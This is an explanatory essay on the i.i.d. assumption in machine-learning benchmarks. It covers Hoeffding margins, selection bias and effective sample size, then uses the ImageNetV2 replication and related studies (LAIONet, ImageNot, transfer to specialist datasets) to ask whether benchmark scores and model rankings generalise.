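# The i.i.d. Assumption in Machine-Learning Benchmarks, and When Sample Size Cannot Replace Sampling Design

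## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what it lets a test score show

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Researchers run many models on the same items and publish the results, usually as a percentage correct. Most readers take that percentage as a forecast. If a model labels 90% of the test images correctly, they expect it to label about 90% of new images correctly.

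The forecast assumes that the test items are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that every item comes from the same probability distribution, and independent means that no draw affects another. Under this assumption, the error of a score shrinks predictably as the test grows. If the assumption fails, ten thousand items may provide no more information about new cases than a few dozen would, and a very large test can give a precise but wrong estimate. Pollsters, medical researchers and ecologists face the same problem when they generalize from the cases they have observed.

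### The held-out test

Researchers usually get test items by holding back part of their data. They shuffle a set of labelled examples (inputs with the correct answers attached), fit a model to one portion, and count its mistakes on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Mistakes on the training portion are not a reliable measure of a model's error on new cases. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the reason with a rule that gives each new case the label of the most similar training example. The rule makes no mistakes on its own training data, because each example's closest match is itself, but it usually makes some on new data. Replacing a training example with a fresh case may change the fitted rule, but replacing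 a held-out example does not, so the rule's expected error is the same on the held-out example and the fresh case. The average error on the held-out part is therefore an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that over many draws of that part, it averages out to the model's error on new cases.

In symbols, let f be the fitted model, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the n test items with their correct answers, and ℓ a loss that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *empirical error* is the share of test items that the model gets wrong:

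R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The *expected error* is the average loss over the whole distribution from which new cases come:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here (X, Y) stands for a random case and its correct answer. Accuracy is one minus the error. Anyone with the test set can compute R̂(f), while R(f) stays out of sight, and the purpose of the test is to get from one to the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the step:

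1. The test data are independent of the model. Nobody trained the model on them, for instance.
2. The test data are an i.i.d. sample from the distribution that defines R(f).
3. There are enough test data for the empirical error to come close to the expected error.

These conditions do not apply to the training data. If a company trains a language model on web text and tests it on medical questions, the score still estimates the model's expected error on medical questions, as long as those questions meet the conditions. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how to relax each one. For time series, statisticians can replace the i.i.d. condition with weaker ones such as stationarity, which means that the series' statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

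Independence between model and test data is easy to lose without noticing. Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not make the error on it unbiased. If a team compares several models on the test set and keeps the best, the winner's score is biased upward, because the team used those same items to choose it. A similar problem arises when a whole field reuses one test set for years, as computer-vision researchers did with ImageNet. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the inference often remains valid despite such reuse, but with wider error bounds. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) offers a remedy in which researchers consult the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single item.

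### Two assumptions in one abbreviation

Independence can fail in speech data. *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes TIMIT, a speech-recognition dataset first prototyped in 1988. It contains 6,300 utterances, ten from each of 630 speakers. A system that mishears one sentence in an unfamiliar accent will probably mishear others by the same person, so the 6,300 results are equivalent to somewhere between 630 and 6,300 independent ones, depending on how strongly each speaker's results are correlated. Splitting the utterances at random would cause a further problem by putting most speakers in both the training and test sets. Test problems that share a template or a software project raise the same difficulty.

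Training and test data followed different distributions in a collection of handwritten digits released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. Even if the students had been drawn independently from the country's schools, their digits would still have followed a different distribution from the employees'. A test score would be a fair estimate of the error on students' handwriting but a poor guide to the error on employees' handwriting. MNIST, which became the best-known digit benchmark, mixed the two sources and split them again so that the training and test sets had the same distribution, although the mixture still represented only those two groups of writers.

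Both failures can occur in a single project. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020), which worked with measurements of sea depth, began with an ordinary random split and then found several ways the split failed. The paper calls one failure, which violated independence, "sequentiality" and another, which violated identical distribution, "diversity."

Textbooks sometimes confuse independence with identical distribution. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains independence as meaning that a dataset "has no bias in its collection". But a researcher could pick students one at a time, with no choice affecting the next, and the draws would be independent yet badly biased for any claim about adults. The two problems need different fixes. If items are related, an analyst can often count the groups of related items and widen the margin of error accordingly.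 That doesn't fix a biased collection, because a wider margin computed from the same data is still centred on the wrong value.

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the i.i.d. assumption is "not directly testable" and treat it as a guideline for collecting data. A dataset has no record of the items that could have been included but were not. Some violations do leave traces, such as duplicates or files in alphabetical order. Seldin recommends shuffling data before the split if its order is meaningless. For data such as product reviews collected over time, he instead suggests training on the earlier reviews and testing on the later ones. A shuffled split would estimate the error on more reviews from the same months, but someone who plans to use the model next year wants to know the error on future reviews.

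### How fast the error shrinks

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that turns "enough test data" into a number. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random quantities, each between 0 and 1 and each with the same mean μ, and let X̄ be their average. Then for any margin ε greater than zero:

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For a test score, Xᵢ is the loss on item i, so X̄ is the empirical error R̂(f). Call the right-hand side δ, the risk of missing by more than the margin, and solve for ε:

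ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 10,000 items, the margin is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points either way. With 50,000 items, it is about 0.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, and a one-point margin takes about 18,400. These are worst-case figures that hold whatever the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.8 points at 10,000 items. The formula does not include population size, so 10,000 random items give the same margin for a population of a billion cases as for one of a million.

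The proof, which Seldin sets out in full, shows where independence is needed. It multiplies the total deviation of the n losses from their means by a positive number λ and takes the exponential. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean) then bounds the chance that the total deviation is at least nε by the expected value of this exponential divided by exp(λnε). The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent quantities the expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), by a lemma that uses only the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Applying the same argument to deviations in the other direction gives the factor 2.

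Without independence, the step from one product to the other fails, and the conclusion can fail too. For example, if a test consists of one item copied 10,000 times, the model scores either 0% or 100%, and adding more copies doesn't change the score.

The inequality depends on all three conditions. The Xᵢ are the losses of a model fixed before anyone looked at the test items. If the items influenced the choice of model, its expected loss on them is no longer R(f). The n in the exponent counts independent draws, so related items make it too large. The mean μ equals the expected error in the claim only if every item comes from the distribution that the claim is about. When all three conditions hold, we can choose any ε and δ, and the formula gives the number of items needed. The 95% means that, of all the test sets the same procedure might have produced, at most 5% would give an average loss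 that differs from R(f) by more than the margin.

### Populations, frames and samples

Survey statisticians have more exact terms for where a sample comes from. The *target population* is the set of all cases that a claim is about. The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the sample is drawn, and the *sampling design* is the rule for selecting cases from it. In a *probability sample*, every case in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A *simple random sample* is a probability sample in which every subset of the chosen size is equally likely to be selected. A *convenience sample* consists of whatever cases were easy to obtain, and their chances of selection are unknown.

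TIMIT belongs in the last category. Its documentation distinguishes eight dialect regions of the United States, but the speakers were mainly employees of one company, Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent of the speakers were men, and the documentation lists 578 of the 630 as White. Barocas and colleagues remark that data collection for machine learning has followed no established theoretical framework. In practice, this has often meant using whatever data was available.

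A random split does not fix this. It makes the held-out part a simple random sample *of the dataset*, so the score generalizes to the dataset with all the guarantees above. The split has no bearing on whether results for the dataset generalize to the target population.

Whether the second step matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the institute's publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of benchmark accuracy have no uncertainty from the selection of questions, only the smaller uncertainty from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. NIST compared the two on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized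 accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider intervals account for the selection of questions from a "superpopulation" of possible ones, and they are correct if the benchmark's questions resemble a random selection from it.

### Why size does not cure bias

The standard measure of an estimate's accuracy is its *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the true value over all the samples that a design could produce. It splits into two parts:

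E[(R̂ − R)²] = Var(R̂) + (E[R̂] − R)²

The variance is the scatter of the estimate from one sample to the next, and it causes *sampling error*, the chance difference between a sample's average and the population's. The other term is the square of the *bias*, which is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. For n independent draws from the target population, the bias is zero and the variance is R(1 − R)/n. Seldin's extreme example is a held-out set of a single item, which gives an unbiased estimate that can only be 0% or 100%. The opposite extreme is an estimate with a fixed error and no scatter, which is more dangerous because repeating the test does not reveal the error.

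Suppose a model solves 80% of the cases in the target population, but the cases it fails are half as likely to enter the test as the cases it solves. This might happen if the cases it fails are the ambiguous ones, and curators discard half of those because annotators disagree about them. Out of every 1,000 cases in the population, the model solves 800 and fails 200. If the test includes one in ten of the solved cases and one in twenty of the failed ones, it contains 80 solved cases and 10 failed ones. The expected score is 80/90, or 88.9%.

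The bias is 8.9 points whatever the size of the test, and its square is 0.0079. A simple random sample of n items has no bias and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/n, or 0.16/n, which equals that squared bias when n is about 20. So even a very large test of this kind is only about as accurate as 20 items drawn at random. Statisticians call that number the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the sample in hand.

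| Items in the test | Typical error, random sample (points) | Typical error, half-rate sample (points) | Effective sample size of the half-rate sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 9.4 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 20 |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.)

The items in this biased test can still be i.i.d., because each can be drawn independently from the same distribution, even though that distribution under-represents some of the items in the target distribution. Hoeffding's inequality therefore still applies, but it bounds the score's distance from 88.9%, not from the true figure of 80%. A score of 88.9% on 10,000 items would give an interval from 87.5% to 90.3%, which is far above 80%. More items drawn the same way would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 88.9%.

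Even a small distortion can limit the effective sample size. If failed cases enter at 94% of the rate of solved ones, the expected score is 81.0%, an error few people would notice. The effective sample size never rises above about 1,700, however many items the curators add.

This kind of error, which arises because inclusion in the sample is related to the quantity measured, is called *selection bias*. Statisticians express the strength of that relation as a *data defect correlation*, the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and the value measured, as they did for US vaccination surveys in 2021. Unequal chances of selection are a problem when the rates are unknown, because an analyst then can't correct for them. If the curators had recorded that they kept ambiguous cases at half the rate of other cases, the design would be a probability sample, and an analyst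 could get back to 80% by counting each ambiguous case twice, a correction known as *weighting*.

### Random draws without a distribution

So far, we have treated R(f) as an average over a probability distribution that produces the cases. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date this way of thinking to the late 19th and early 20th centuries, when statisticians began to model populations as distributions and to ask what a random draw could reveal about them. In 1693, Edmond Halley used the recorded births and deaths of one town, Breslau, to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, without modeling the population as a distribution.

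Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that in social settings no such distribution exists, and that researchers should not assume one even as an idealization. They object to using the frequencies in the whole population over some period, because these depend on the period chosen. Few people share any detailed combination of attributes, so ten and twenty years of records can give quite different rates for the same combination. Suppose that three people among millions have a certain very favourable credit profile, and two of them happened to default. Nobody would want a lender to treat two-thirds as the true risk for that profile. Also, people who appear in past data will not turn up again as new cases, whereas independent draws from a fixed distribution allow repeats.

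They support the point about periods with an experiment on US census data. For each of the four largest states, they trained pairs of models to predict income, one on data from 2017 alone and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The tuned models' predictions differed by at least 10% for about 10% of the people in the 2018 data. This is good evidence that individual probabilities depend on the analyst's choices. It bears less directly on test scores, which are averages, and accuracy on the 2018 data hardly depended on the training period. But when Höltgen and Williamson trained models on 2014 data and tested them on later years, average performance fell with each year.

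Their replacement is an urn. Take a finite population, draw some of its members at random without putting any back, and ask how well the drawn members match those that remain. Their main theorem starts with l + k cases that have yes-or-no labels, of which l go into the training set, and k is at least as large as l. The models come from a class with *VC dimension* h, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Write v for a model's error rate on the training set and u′ for its error rate on the k remaining cases. The theorem bounds the share of all possible draws in which any model in the class has a gap between u′ and v of more than ε. For l greater than 2/ε, that share is below

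9 · ((2l)ʰ / h!) · exp(−ε²l/4)

The proof adapts an argument by Vladimir Vapnik. Suppose we draw another l cases from those that remain. If the remainder differs from the training set by more than ε, at least half of the possible second draws will differ from the training set by more than ε/2. We then only need to count the ways of dividing 2l cases into two halves that differ by more than ε/2, which we can do without a probability distribution.

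The theorem covers every model in the class at once, including the one that fits the training set best, so it requires a lot of data. With h = 10 and a gap of five points, the bound falls below 5% only at about 190,000 training cases. A held-out test of one fixed model needs far fewer, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a five-point margin with about 740 items. Seldin shows that the inequality also holds, with the same bound, for draws without replacement from a finite population. Such draws are not independent, but their dependence makes the score more accurate. If the first items are easier than average, the remaining ones are harder than average and pull the score back. Robert Serfling's sharper inequality, which Bardenet and Maillard (2013) improved in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, accounts for this and tightens as the sample approaches the whole population.

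A defender of the usual idealization can point out that the margins in these results barely change, and that Höltgen and Williamson's theorem becomes Vapnik's original as k grows without limit, so assuming a fictitious distribution does not distort the numerical results for large populations. Höltgen and Williamson also accept data-generating distributions for gambling devices and random-number generators. They allow that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be benign, which weakens the case against it for tests made of text. The defender can add that many claims concern questions nobody has written yet. No list of those questions exists to draw from, and a distribution over possible questions at least provides a way to talk about them. Höltgen and Williamson reply that an analyst who speaks of "the distribution" need never say which people, places and years it covers,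 and they want that choice stated openly.

For test scores, their version has one clear advantage. The theorem counts draws, and Höltgen and Williamson note that the count becomes a probability only on the further assumption that all draws are equally likely. A simple random sample makes them equally likely, and other people can check whether someone took one, whereas "i.i.d. from the true distribution" doesn't describe an event that anyone could check. This advantage disappears when the population includes future cases. Nobody can draw at random from next year's borrowers, so a lender who relies on last year's test has to assume, in either framework, that the two years are alike.

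## ImageNet and its 2019 replication

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. For much of the 2010s, image-classification researchers measured their progress on a 1,000-class portion that the ImageNet team had assembled for a yearly competition. In 2019, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley repeated the collection procedure and tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Later work has traced most of the drop to how the new images were selected, and has found datasets on which a model's ImageNet rank poorly predicts its performance.

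### Where the images came from

The ImageNet team took its classes from WordNet, a database of English in which sets of synonyms form a hierarchy (huskies are working dogs, and working dogs are dogs). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team filled these classes. The team entered the synonyms, and their translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish, into image search engines. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the images that showed the object. The team kept an image if enough of the workers who saw it agreed, and the threshold varied by class. More than 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part.

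The 2012 competition version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the team never released. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so these serve as the test set in practice. The training images came from several search engines and the validation images almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so the two sets were not i.i.d. draws from one distribution.

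The population that the validation images represent is hard to name. They are a convenience sample, because an image's chance of being included depended on who had uploaded it, how the search engine ranked it and whether annotators agreed about its content. The mix of classes doesn't match how often they occur in the world either. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the organizers first picked classes at random from more than 5,000 and later added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. Each breed counts as much in the score as any other class.

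The validation images are best described as representing whatever ImageNet's procedure would yield if someone ran it again. This description is circular, but it can be tested by repeating the procedure.

### Running the procedure again

Recht and colleagues used the WordNet synonyms to search Flickr for pictures from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after the competition data was released, because the ImageNet team might already have used the best pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ordering might rely on models trained on ImageNet, and would then favour pictures that such models already recognize. After extra searches for classes that were short of good pictures, they had 208,145 candidates.

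Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the definition of a class with a grid of 48 pictures, and ticked the pictures that matched. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. Every grid included at least six pictures from the original validation set, so the same workers judged old and new pictures. For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the original pictures into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.

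Finally, they removed near-duplicates and looked through every picture themselves, replacing unsuitable ones until none were left, which took 33 rounds. At one point, about half of the great white shark pictures showed statues or museum models. Such pictures were rarer in the original ImageNet, so the team replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. They ran no model on the pictures until the set was complete. The finished set, known as ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. A larger set would have required pictures from a longer period, and Recht and colleagues worried that the content would drift.

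They then tested 67 models, from older methods to the best of 2018. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy on original images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
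| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

None of the 30 best models moved by more than three places in the ranking. The top four changed order, but their accuracies on the new images were within 0.1 points of each other, so the change means little. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss of accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

They also repeated the exercise for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on 2,000 new images.

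### Chance, reuse or a different distribution

For any one model, write R̂(S) for its error on the original test set S, and R(D) for its expected error over the distribution D behind that set. Let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts, which look like this when a drop in accuracy counts as positive:

R̂(S′) − R̂(S) = [R(D) − R̂(S)] + [R(D′) − R(D)] + [R̂(S′) − R(D′)]

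The *adaptivity gap*, R(D) − R̂(S), is how much tuning on the old test set has made the model look better than it is. The *distribution gap*, R(D′) − R(D), is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions. The *generalization gap*, R̂(S′) − R(D′), is the sampling error in the new test set.

Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop in accuracy on the new images. Nobody had tuned a model on these images, so the usual margins of error apply. With 10,000 images, they are at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, and two points at 99.99%.

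Reuse of the test set was the popular suspect. Later models had behind them more rounds of tuning on the same 50,000 images than earlier ones. If the tuning had exploited quirks of those particular images, the later models should have lost the most on new ones. They lost slightly less. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new. Across the models, a straight line fits well:

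new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A slope above 1 means each point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

Recht and colleagues also retrained the ResNet-50 model five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of ImageNet's training images and replacing them with the validation images. The model's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among its top five guesses, was about 92.6% on every held-out set and 92.5% on the validation set. On ImageNetV2 it was 84.7%, a drop that testing on random splits of the original data did not predict.

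This evidence does not rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, since the slope would then be the same. Ruling out this form of overfitting would require a test set that the original team had split off at random and kept unused, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They still considered a distribution gap the most likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

Such a gap can be very hard to detect. For CIFAR-10, the best network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet common models were about 8 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the old ones.

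### How selection frequency moves the score

Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates to find out what the annotators' judgements contributed. Each set had ten images per class, with labels the researchers had checked.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from original (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
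| Any image with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The average score varies by 14 points depending on the rule used to select the images. That is about the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the convolutional networks (the dominant type of image model at the time) that came after AlexNet. Drawing more images under each rule would not have closed the gaps between the three averages.

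In the first row of the table, however, annotators selected the matched images slightly more often than the originals, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The matched images should therefore have been slightly easier, but models did almost 12 points worse on them.

### Noise that turns into bias

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) solved most of the puzzle. Ten annotators give a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. The estimates are right on average, but matching pictures on them still produces a bias. The paper compares this to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is tossed ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but on the next toss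 they will land heads only half the time.

Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class. If seven or eight out of ten annotators selected a candidate, its true selection frequency is therefore quite likely to be lower than the observed one. An original ImageNet picture with the same observed frequency probably has a higher true frequency than the candidate, because it had already passed one round of selection.

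A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among Flickr candidates, and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, among original ImageNet pictures. Each picture gets n annotators, of whom k select it. To make the readings match, the curators must accept candidates at a rate proportional to α + k. On average k equals ns, so a candidate's chance of acceptance is proportional to α + ns. The ns part favours good pictures, as it should, but the α part lets in candidates of any quality. The new set then has this mixture of true selection frequencies:

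n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β)

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators per picture, 71% of the mixture comes from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered Flickr pool. With 40 annotators, the unfiltered share falls to 9%. Adding pictures does not reduce this bias, because the number of pictures does not appear in the formula.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each picture from ImageNetV2 and from part of the original set. The originals averaged 85.2% and the new pictures 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, was actually 4.5 points behind. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because only workers with a good record could take part, but the same workers judged both sets without knowing which was which. The bias also shows up in the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching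 with five annotators per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated how accurate models would have been on new pictures whose true selection frequencies matched the originals. Reweighting the new pictures by the frequencies measured with 40 annotators cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are still somewhat noisy, so some bias remains. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

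Most of the drop therefore came from a fault in the matching. The remaining 3.6 points could come from both overfitting and other differences between the two sets, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two. For example, annotators' standards may have changed over the years. The original pictures would then have passed the old standards before being judged by the new ones, while the new pictures were judged only by the new ones.

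The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. For the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models no longer gain more on the new images than on the old and, within that margin, may gain slightly less. Serious overfitting would still require a slope well below 1, so the 2019 conclusion holds in a milder form. Years of reuse did little visible harm to comparisons between models.

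### Choosing images by their captions

If annotators' agreement made ImageNet easier, a version that no annotator had filtered should be harder. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) built such a version by searching LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, for ImageNet's classes. They kept an image if its caption contained one of a class's WordNet synonyms and was close in meaning to the class's name and definition, as measured by a language model. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

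Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet when every class counted equally. When each class counted in proportion to its frequency in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points. Both scores use the same images, so the second fall comes entirely from changing the population that the score describes. ImageNet's designers chose to weight classes equally when they gave each class 50 validation images.

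Shirali and Hardt attribute the first fall to a difference in what the selection could depend on. When images are selected by caption alone, two images with the same caption have the same chance of being included, however unusual one of them looks. Annotators who see the images can reject the unusual ones, which leaves stereotypical images of each class. The data fit this explanation. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and models did poorly in those classes. Versions of ImageNetV2 with lower selection frequencies also resembled LAIONet more closely.

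However, LAION includes only images that matched their captions according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. An image's appearance therefore had some influence on its selection, and LAION is not a neutral sample of the web. CLIP's accuracy differed by only about two percentage points between ImageNet and LAIONet. This suggests that LAIONet's images are not inherently much harder to classify, although CLIP may have an advantage on images it helped to filter.

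### The case for rankings

The absolute scores look fragile, but the strongest defence of benchmarks is that this doesn't matter. Hardt argues that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings do, and he calls rankings the main "scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, ImageNet never had to represent a population. Researchers needed to know which of two methods to build on, and a biased sample is good enough for that if it ranks them correctly.

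There is a statistical reason to expect this: the difference between two models' scores is itself an average over the test items, and the way items are selected biases that difference only if an item's inclusion is related to which of the two models gets it right. When curators leave out hard images, both scores rise, and much of the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put the defence to a severe test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset with ImageNet's dimensions, 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but made it different in almost every other way. They picked WordNet classes that do not occur in ImageNet and took the images from LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind as LAION-400M. A program selected the images by comparing captions with class definitions, and no person checked the labels. A network trained to tell ImageNet pictures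 from ImageNot pictures was right 97% of the time.

They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to designs from the early 2020s. Because they knew which order they hoped to see, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their relative gains also matched closely. When they divided each accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the two sets of ratios had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

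ImageNot's labels contain many errors, but these seem not to have changed the ranking of models. If a share η of the labels in a yes-or-no task is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a scores η + (1 − 2η)a, so more accurate models still score higher as long as η is below one half. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a stronger theoretical result from Hardt's group, that with unreliable annotators, the best policy for comparing models is to collect one label per item. Estimating selection frequency, by contrast, requires many annotators per image, as the trouble with ImageNetV2 shows.

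Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion about ImageNet. They find good support for treating a score as an estimate of performance on ImageNet-like data, apart from the worry about reuse. They reject inferring absolute scores on other image benchmarks from ImageNet scores, but accept that model rankings carry over. They are more cautious about image classification in general, partly because every ImageNet picture has a single label, although by one estimate about 20% have several plausible ones. When experts relabelled the images and allowed several answers, the gains from one model to the next shrank.

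### When the order does not carry over

Recht and colleagues offer a small model of why rankings might survive a change of test set. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the classifier be right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

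Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a higher μ and lowers every score, but the more skilful classifier always scores higher. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" presents this model only as an illustration, and it assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers.

Without that assumption, the models' order can reverse. Suppose model A is right on 90% of studio photographs and 50% of snapshots, while model B is right on 80% and 70%. On a test with four studio photographs to every snapshot, A scores 82% and B scores 78%. On an even mix, A scores 70% and B scores 75%. A larger test with the first mix would only make A's lead on that mix more certain.

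Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-pretrained models, with thorough hyperparameter tuning, on each of six image datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes. From AlexNet upwards, models with higher ImageNet accuracy mostly did better on these datasets too, but among models above 70% on ImageNet the relation nearly vanished. A ten-point gain on ImageNet went with gains (on scales from 0 to 100) of about three points on microscope images of proteins and one point on wildlife photographs from camera traps. On skin lesions, diabetic eye disease, cassava leaves and satellite images, the gain was half a point or less.

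The models still had room to improve on the eye-disease data, so the flat line there can't be explained by their having reached the best possible score. The winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936 on the official measure. With extra data and other improvements, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, and ResNet-152 reached only 0.890 even though it is the better of the two on ImageNet.

In 2019, Kornblith and others found that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on 12 other datasets, a result that defenders of rankings often cite. Fang and colleagues also noticed that all 12 came from the web, many through the same search engines as ImageNet. ImageNot's pictures come from the web too. The evidence for stable rankings thus rests on a convenience sample of datasets and is little guide to pictures from clinics or satellites. Origin can't be the whole explanation, since there was still some gain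 on the protein and camera-trap images, which did not come from the web.

The choice of models also matters. Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine milestone architectures, partly for their popularity, and an architecture tends to become popular when it works on many people's data. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2021 study by Tuggener and others found that, for 500 convolutional architectures trained from scratch, accuracy on several datasets from outside the web correlated poorly with accuracy on ImageNet. For models that learn from images and text together, *LOVM* (2023) likewise found that a fixed ImageNet ranking did not capture how the order of models changes between datasets.

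These studies tested image models, but most of the benchmarks that attract attention in 2026 test language models and agents. Results for these are similar so far. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared rankings on public tasks with rankings on tasks held back by the benchmark's makers. It found a Kendall's τ of 0.87, which means that about 6 or 7 in every 100 pairs of models changed order. Like ImageNetV2, this was a test on tasks of the same kind. *SHELF* (2026) used datasets that differed more, ranking 24 text-embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers) on an artificial library catalogue and two natural collections. The rankings on the two natural collections had a correlation of 0.958. They agreed less with the ranking on the artificial catalogue, but with only 24 models the difference could be due to chance.

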